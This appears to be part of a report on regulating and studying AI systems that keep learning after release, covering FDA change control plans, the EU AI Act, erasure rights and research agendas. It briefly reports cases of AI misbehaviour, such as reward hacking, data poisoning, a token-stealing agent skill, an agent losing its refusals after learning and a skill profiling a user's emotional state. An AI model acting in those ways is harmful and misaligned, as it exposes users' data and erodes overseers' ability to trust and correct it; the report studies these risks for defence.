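Regulators usually approve one version of a product and require a new application if the manufacturer changes it significantly. Under that rule, a system that keeps learning would need approval repeatedly. Medical device regulators have developed the most detailed alternative, which is to approve certain changes in advance. The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

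### The predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. Such plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022.

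The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, and the current version, from August 2025, keeps them. One part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and how often the manufacturer expects to make it. It also states whether people or software will carry out the change, and whether all devices will change in the same way or versions will differ by hospital or patient. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

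The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against a pass mark set in advance, and release the update. The manufacturer has to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which guards against the gradual decline known as bio-creep. The guidance also suggests that the manufacturer explain what would stop somebody from maliciously adding or deleting training data.

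The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change on its own. It then covers how one change might affect another and the combined effect of all the changes.

### One update, step by step

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program for intensive care units that reads patients' heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original program detects 90% of emergencies and the plan requires every later version to detect at least 88%.

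The manufacturer collects new recordings, keeps the test patients separate from the training patients, and retrains the model. False alarms fall significantly, and the new version detects 1,790 of 2,000 test emergencies, or 89.5%. The manufacturer can be 95% confident that the true rate is above 88.4%, so the update passes. If the test had included only 500 emergencies, the same detection rate would have given a lower limit of 87.2%, and the update would have failed. The manufacturer would then have had to record the failure and keep the old version.

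Once a change passes testing, the manufacturer updates the device's label, tells users about the change, files its records and releases the new version. The FDA does not review the change because it has already reviewed the method.

Suppose the retrained model can also predict that a patient will become unstable. The manufacturer would have to submit a new application before advertising this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another of the FDA's examples, a program that examines skin lesions for primary care clinicians would need a new application before it could advise patients directly.

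A change can also fall outside a plan because of how the manufacturer carries it out. In a third example, a plan allows a program that recommends ventilator settings to adapt to particular hospitals. The manufacturer retrains the program as planned but has to use a different standard for deciding which settings are right, so this update also needs a new application. Departing from a plan can make a device illegal to sell, and changes to the plan itself usually need authorisation.

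Regulators elsewhere are adopting similar limits. In August, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). The document limits these plans to changes within a program's original purpose, according to Al-Faruque's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (2026).

### Plans in use

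Most manufacturers of AI devices do not yet use these plans. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. More than half of those 28 were in radiology. A notice in Medtech Insight's *Global 'Essential Principles' Of Safety And Performance* gives a total of around 107 devices with plans, though some of these may not use AI.

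*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how developers followed a plan to update Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall accuracy as the original, on patients whose data was not used in training. The developers also had to confirm that it was not unacceptably worse than the previous version for any subgroup they assessed.

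Fibresolve is a frozen model that its developers occasionally replace. The FDA's guidance also covers devices that update themselves automatically, and the agency suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go. But it commits only to considering plans for automatic updates, and advises manufacturers to discuss them with the agency first. The counts above do not show how many authorised plans allow automatic updates, so they are weak evidence that the system works for continuous learning.

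### Devices built on generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA asked for advice on medical devices that use generative AI, such as a chatbot that tells patients whether to go to hospital. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the agency's discussion paper. These devices can change through new prompts, new sources of information or further training, or because another company updates the underlying model, possibly without the manufacturer's knowledge.

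The FDA is considering a process modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would undergo standard tests of its knowledge and safety, and would then have to perform well in more realistic conditions. Checks would continue once it was in use. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring might include repeating the original tests, having clinicians review samples of the device's answers, and watching for declining performance.

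Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) strongly supports accepting less evidence before release in exchange for more monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before release examines only one version, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also proposes rerunning a test every night to detect unannounced changes to the underlying model. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device manufacturers, which would save money if they needed less evidence before release. Its argument for monitoring is sound, but monitoring detects many failures only after patients have encountered them. Monitoring is therefore a better substitute for early evidence when mistakes are minor and quickly noticed.

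The existing rules may also miss gradual changes. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that a design change triggers new checks after release, but generative AI may change continuously without any distinct modification. Lenz adds that the FDA has been reluctant in practice to accept monitoring in place of earlier evidence.

FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it does not change policy. The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

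### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or control safety features in products. Before release, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, security and human oversight. A new assessment is required after a substantial modification, which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

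Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply.

For example, a program might rank job applicants and retrain each month on managers' decisions about whom to interview. If the provider has documented the retraining and the limits on how performance may change, an update within those limits needs no new assessment. The program would need a new assessment if it were used to decide whom to dismiss, because its purpose would have changed. It would also need one if an unplanned shift made it discriminate against older applicants and it no longer complied as a result.

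The same program could create a feedback loop. Managers mostly interview the people it ranks highly, so it learns little about the applicants it ranks low. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. In this case, the provider might have managers interview a few applicants chosen at random. The article sets no numerical limit, so providers will depend on technical standards to know how far they must reduce the risk.

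The Act gives providers more discretion than the FDA gives device manufacturers. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outside body has to approve their plans for learning. The Act still requires them to monitor their systems after release, and authorities can investigate.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay is meant to give companies access to the necessary standards before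 the rules apply. Some other obligations began on 2 December 2026, but they concern newly prohibited practices and the transparency of AI-generated content, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

High-risk systems on the market before the new dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. This exemption will be difficult to apply to adaptive systems, because a system released in 2027 may never have had a conformity assessment, so there may be no official record of which later changes its provider had planned.

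### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when a company no longer needs the data or has processed it unlawfully. The company normally has one month to respond. Exceptions include data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim.

The right clearly covers a message in an office assistant's memory, but it is less clear when it covers the weights of a model trained on that message. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, was more cautious. Under its December 2024 opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, or of obtaining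 it through queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case.

The board's test fits the technical evidence better, since researchers have extracted personal information from some models but not others. The test is harder to apply to an adaptive system because the next update could change the result.

Regulators can require a company to delete a whole model. The board lists this as a possible remedy for unlawful training when lesser measures would not be enough. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Deleting a system that has learned from thousands of people could destroy years of legitimate learning, so developers have a strong reason to keep personal data out of shared weights.

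Removing the influence of someone's data from a medical model can also conflict with the model's approval, because unlearning or retraining changes the model. Unlearning can also weaken its other protections. If the change could significantly affect safety and the manufacturer's plan does not cover it, the manufacturer may need new authorisation before releasing the corrected version. Manufacturers could avoid this by including deletion requests in their plans, with tests for both privacy and safety.

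### NIST's technical guidance

NIST does not approve AI products, but its guidance can help developers decide what to control. In its 2025 report on adversarial machine learning, NIST warns that defences against prompt injection are incomplete. It suggests that designers assume an attack may succeed and limit what a model can do when exposed to untrusted content. For a self-evolving agent, it makes sense for those limits to cover writing to its own memory and skills, as well as sending emails or making payments.

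NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, deals more directly with updates. Organisations following it decide which changes to a system need control, consider the effects on security and privacy before approving them, and keep records. In 2025, NIST began adapting these controls to AI, including single agents and groups of agents. An organisation that treated an agent's new skills as controlled changes could not let Hermes's background program save them without review. The guidance does not explain how to review such changes quickly enough when an agent makes hundreds a day.

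### Can a plan cover continuous, personal learning?

A regulator could in principle authorise a plan with updates as frequent as Composer's, provided the tests were fixed. Frequent updates suit Composer partly because users show within minutes whether they want to keep its edits. A hospital may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right, so a diagnostic program updated at that rate could change hundreds of times before anyone had the evidence to judge the first update.

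Evidence is even scarcer when a system learns separately for each site or user. In the intensive care example, a version that detects 89.5% of emergencies must be tested on about 1,130 emergencies to show that it meets the 88% minimum. A hospital with 200 emergencies a year would take more than five years to test its own version. A program that adapted to each patient could never be tested this way, because no patient has enough emergencies.

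A plan can still cover personal learning if the system has only a few possible states. If each monitor can switch among only 20 alarm settings, and the manufacturer has tested them all, the monitor can adapt to a patient without entering an untested state, although it could still end up on the wrong setting. An office assistant that can remember any sentence has far too many possible states to test. Listing every acceptable correction in the plan would leave the assistant with nothing to learn, but a vague plan, such as "the assistant will learn from corrections", would permit almost anything, including the false address for medical forms.

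Regulators could approve the update rule instead of its results, but this depends on the trajectory testing that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, which is still unproven. Until it is proven, regulators have good reason to authorise continuous learning only within tested boundaries, and to require a new application before a system goes beyond them.

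## What research agendas have been proposed, and where do they disagree?

AI safety researchers have published lists of open problems about learning since at least 2016, but learning after release was only one topic among many in the early lists. It is the main subject of several agendas from 2026. These agendas agree that testing a system once before release is not enough. They disagree about what form learning should take, what testers should watch, how much anyone can prove, and whether developers should wait.

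### The agendas of 2016 and 2017

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five problems that can lead to accidents. Side effects, reward hacking and limited oversight come from a goal that is wrong or impractical to check often. The other two, unsafe exploration and distributional shift (conditions unlike those in training), arise from the learning process. The paper illustrated unsafe exploration with a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.

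Of the five problems, safe exploration was the closest to learning after release, but much of the advice was to learn in safer ways, such as in a simulator or from human demonstrations. Amodei and colleagues only briefly mentioned systems that alternate between learning and deployment. They framed distributional shift as a model being trained under one set of conditions and then used, unchanged, under another.

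Work on safe exploration has since produced shields and limits on expected cost, which suit systems with narrow tasks. Amodei and colleagues had already warned that designers could not list every danger for an agent in a complex setting, and this is still the main obstacle for general-purpose models. Test-time adaptation, one response to distributional shift, gave attackers a new way to interfere with models. The GPT-4o update exposed the public to reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases to find what the original framework had missed.

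*A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017) listed continual learning first among its nine research directions. At the time, companies typically updated their models daily, or hourly at best, which was too slow for a machine in a fast-changing environment. Stoica and colleagues also connected learning with security and privacy. They warned that systems retrained on data from unreliable sources were particularly vulnerable to poisoning, citing Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that quickly developed a dark personality after exposure to Twitter messages.

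Stoica and colleagues proposed recording which data caused which change, so that an operator who discovered a fraudulent source could replay the learning without it. Researchers have made progress on the records, for example by labeling agents' memories with their sources, but replaying the learning still takes too much computation for most large models. Stoica and colleagues also wanted differential privacy to hold while a system keeps releasing results. They suggested privacy limits that cover only recent data, because older data is often less sensitive. Such limits would suit auction bids but not an epilepsy diagnosis, which stays sensitive.

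*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) added a difficulty that neither list emphasised. People want open-ended systems because such systems can invent things nobody expected, so strict control may remove the reason for building them.

### The proposals of 2026

The January essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls for a theory of what "safe" means for a system that changes, including which properties survive learning, and for research on how a model's internal features change as it learns. It also recommends that designers separate the parts that learn from the parts that stay fixed, and log what the system learned and when. Without such logs, it may be impossible to tell whether the original training or later learning caused an accident. Finally, it recommends that regulators accept that test results expire, with each report stating how long its findings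 should remain valid.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that safety measures lose a "last-mover advantage" when models learn after release, because safety training no longer has the final influence on behaviour. Researchers who share this concern have proposed more specific projects. One would train a model to pursue different goals in two contexts, then test how it resolves the conflict when a situation calls for both. Another would ask a model to revise its written principles repeatedly and see whether it eventually stops changing them. A third would run the original and updated models side by side. The updated model would write the answers until its choices departed too far from the original's, and then the original would take over.

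The two surveys of self-evolving agents focus on long-term testing and repair. Lin and colleagues want developers to track safety across many updates, to catch gradual declines in safety that are too small for a single test to detect. They also want guarantees for whole populations of agents, since agents that are safe individually may develop unsafe behaviour together.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* proposes that repairs cover everything an agent derived from a bad update, and that the agent be tested again once learning resumes. When several agents hold the derived items, it separates three steps: telling the other agents about the fault, getting confirmation that they have withdrawn the items, and checking that the items no longer affect them. The survey also recommends letting users challenge what an agent has learned and see whether the correction changes its later behaviour.

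These agendas are not entirely independent. Some researchers, including Ruixiao Lin and Shouling Ji, worked on both surveys. Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who co-wrote the case for testing behavioural trajectories, also commented on the Oxford essay.

### Readable text or weights?

Some researchers want agents to store as much of their learning as possible in ordinary language, where people can read, edit and delete it. They also argue that this choice could be hard to reverse, because once developers have built debugging tools and shared memories around text, a method that stores learning in opaque weights would have to perform much better to be worth the switch.

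Separate entries are also easier to test than weights, for which no equally direct test exists. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) describes a test that stops an agent's learning partway through a series of tasks, then compares its performance on later tasks with its full store and with one entry removed. In one series, the structure of a database changes after the twentieth task, learning stops after the thirtieth, and the last ten tasks are used to identify which stored entries do harm.

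The method uses five paired runs for each entry, so testing 200 entries on ten tasks each could take 10,000 pairs of runs. It can also miss harm involving more than one entry. For example, if two entries contain the same wrong address, removing either one alone changes nothing.

Critics of the text-based approach doubt that it can support enough learning. Language models struggle to use many interrelated ideas in their context windows, and the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that open-ended learning is impossible without changing weights. Longer context windows might help. According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year, and leading models are getting much better at using them. But a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read, so text on that scale is too long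 for people to read in practice.

Readable text can also be dangerous. Nobody inspected the code of the token-stealing skill in Hermes, even though it was open to inspection. Text is still less risky than weights in one way, because an operator who finds a bad skill can delete it.

 

To help settle the matter, researchers could give two copies of an agent the same months of work, let one learn through text and the other through weights, and plant the same faults in both. If the text-based copy worked nearly as well and reviewers removed far more of its faults, developers would have little reason to prefer weights. A compromise is to reserve text for the changes that matter most for safety. Prompt optimisation is one way to learn through text. A language model reads scored examples of another model's work and rewrites that model's instructions, but this doesn't yet match the performance of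 training the weights.

### Behaviour or internal mechanisms?

The Oxford essay compares present safety tests to a driving test for a car that rebuilds its own engine afterwards. It proposes checking instead that the internal mechanisms that keep a model safe are still intact. If researchers knew which 50 internal features made a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those 50 after every update instead of sampling from an endless supply of prompts. They might also see the features weaken before the model's behaviour changed. The proof that no test of outputs can guarantee safety after the next update strengthens this argument, although trying the update on a copy first also solves part of that problem.

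The main objection is that the fault may lie outside the mechanism. SE-Agent refused far fewer harmful requests after learning, even though its weights had not changed. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives subtler examples, such as a system that grows more certain about an unresolved question over many conversations, or infers a user's personal weakness in one context and uses it in an unrelated one. Each reply might look harmless, so the paper recommends that evaluators test whole histories, varying the order of disclosures, the gaps between sessions and the memory settings. It adds that tests with simulated users can reveal such patterns but cannot show that real people become distressed or dependent.

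The disagreement is mostly about priorities, since the Oxford essay presents internal monitoring as a complement to behavioural tests. Researchers could compare the two by training a hundred copies of a model on ordinary tasks until some stopped refusing harmful requests. Internal monitoring would deserve priority if it gave earlier warnings than a short behavioural test, with no more false alarms, on copies not used to design the monitor. Researchers would still need to check memories and tools separately.

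### How much can anyone prove?

One of Lin and colleagues' five priorities is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system obeys a rule. They cite SEVerA, a method for building self-evolving agents with verified properties, as a first step. The best argument for this work is that it doesn't require defining every kind of harm. A proof could show, for example, that an agent never makes a payment without approval, however much it rewrites its skills.

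One reply is that such a proof covers only the specified rule. Updates can also interact, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a central constraint on systems that improve themselves. For example, a new skill that summarises customer records and another that publishes summaries on a website could each be safe alone, but together they could publish private information. Lin and colleagues think the hardest case is a system that can change its own verifier.

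*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes a proof that, under certain assumptions, a system cannot keep its safety unchanged while evolving continuously in complete isolation. The proof does not rule out guarantees for systems that people supervise, because supervision ends the isolation. The survey treats the result as a design constraint, not a law about every real system.

Guarantees about particular actions therefore seem attainable, but a guarantee against harm in general does not. A convincing test would have a general-purpose agent change its own memory, skills and code thousands of times while independent attackers tried to make it break a rule it had been proven to follow. If the rule held and the agent remained useful, developers could reasonably rely on proofs for an agent's most dangerous permissions. If attackers succeeded by violating the proof's assumptions, the guarantee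 would be much less useful in practice.

### Should developers limit learning until tests catch up?

The case for limits is that developers can now create changes faster than anyone can test them, and some changes are hard to undo. Waiting may also forgo fewer benefits than enthusiasts expect. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that existing studies do not establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

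But a frozen model repeats mistakes that users have corrected and lacks information about software released after its training. Developers may also limit learning unevenly. A company could restrict it in its public products while using freely learning agents internally, and a competitor could release an open-weights agent without any limits.

The Oxford essay takes a middle position, arguing that there is still time to prepare because large-scale continual learning had not reached the leading models. But its definition of continual learning excludes memory features, and Cursor described Composer's five-hour training cycle only two months later. Composer is a borderline case and does not refute the essay, but it suggests that there may be little time. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* notes that the lack of suitable safety methods could delay deployment, which gives developers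 a commercial reason to improve the tests.

Safety researchers also face a dilemma, because their work can help make systems more capable. A safer learning method may also be a better one, and developers who want risky abilities can use a benchmark for those abilities as a target. Training on human feedback made chatbots safe enough for the public but probably also sped up the development of more capable models.

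The most useful missing evidence is a measure of how often systems become less safe through ordinary use. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* proposes giving an agent only harmless experience, asking it the same safety questions throughout, and recording which updates it accepted and rejected. Broad limits would be hard to justify if many kinds of agent stayed safe through a year of such learning, but developers would have good reason to wait if agents often became less safe. Until somebody runs this test, strict limits make the most sense where mistakes are severe or irreversible.

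### Privacy, security and support

The agendas give privacy uneven attention. Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy and security but set both aside to concentrate on accidents, whereas Stoica and colleagues included them. The Oxford essay also leaves them aside, and its examples involve neither an attacker nor a leak of personal data. The projects on goals and values also have little to do with privacy.

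This omission matters most for readable memory, because an intruder can use the same text that helps an auditor. In one of Lin and colleagues' test cases, a user tells Hermes in confidence about stress at work and trouble sleeping. Hermes turns the conversation into a lasting skill that looks for signs of the user's emotional state. Lin and colleagues want privacy guarantees that cover a system's whole history of learning instead of a single training run. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* adds that a thorough search for traces of deleted data may itself expose sensitive information.

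Researchers also disagree about how closely to join safety and security. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) argues that a monitor must distinguish an attack from an ordinary decline in safe operation. This helps with repair, since an attack may require blocking an account, while a decline may require retraining. But the office assistant's false address looked the same whether a clerk or an outsider supplied it. A monitor should therefore stop the assistant from using the address before trying to determine intent.

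Companies and training programmes have supported some of the work so far. Staff at Ant Group worked on Lin and colleagues' survey, and staff at Alibaba, OPPO and Rakuten contributed to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*. Through SPAR, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, Tim Hua has proposed a project on how models' values change. Many of the other projects still need someone to take them on, and the researchers who proposed the experiments on conflicting goals and revised principles do not plan to run them soon.
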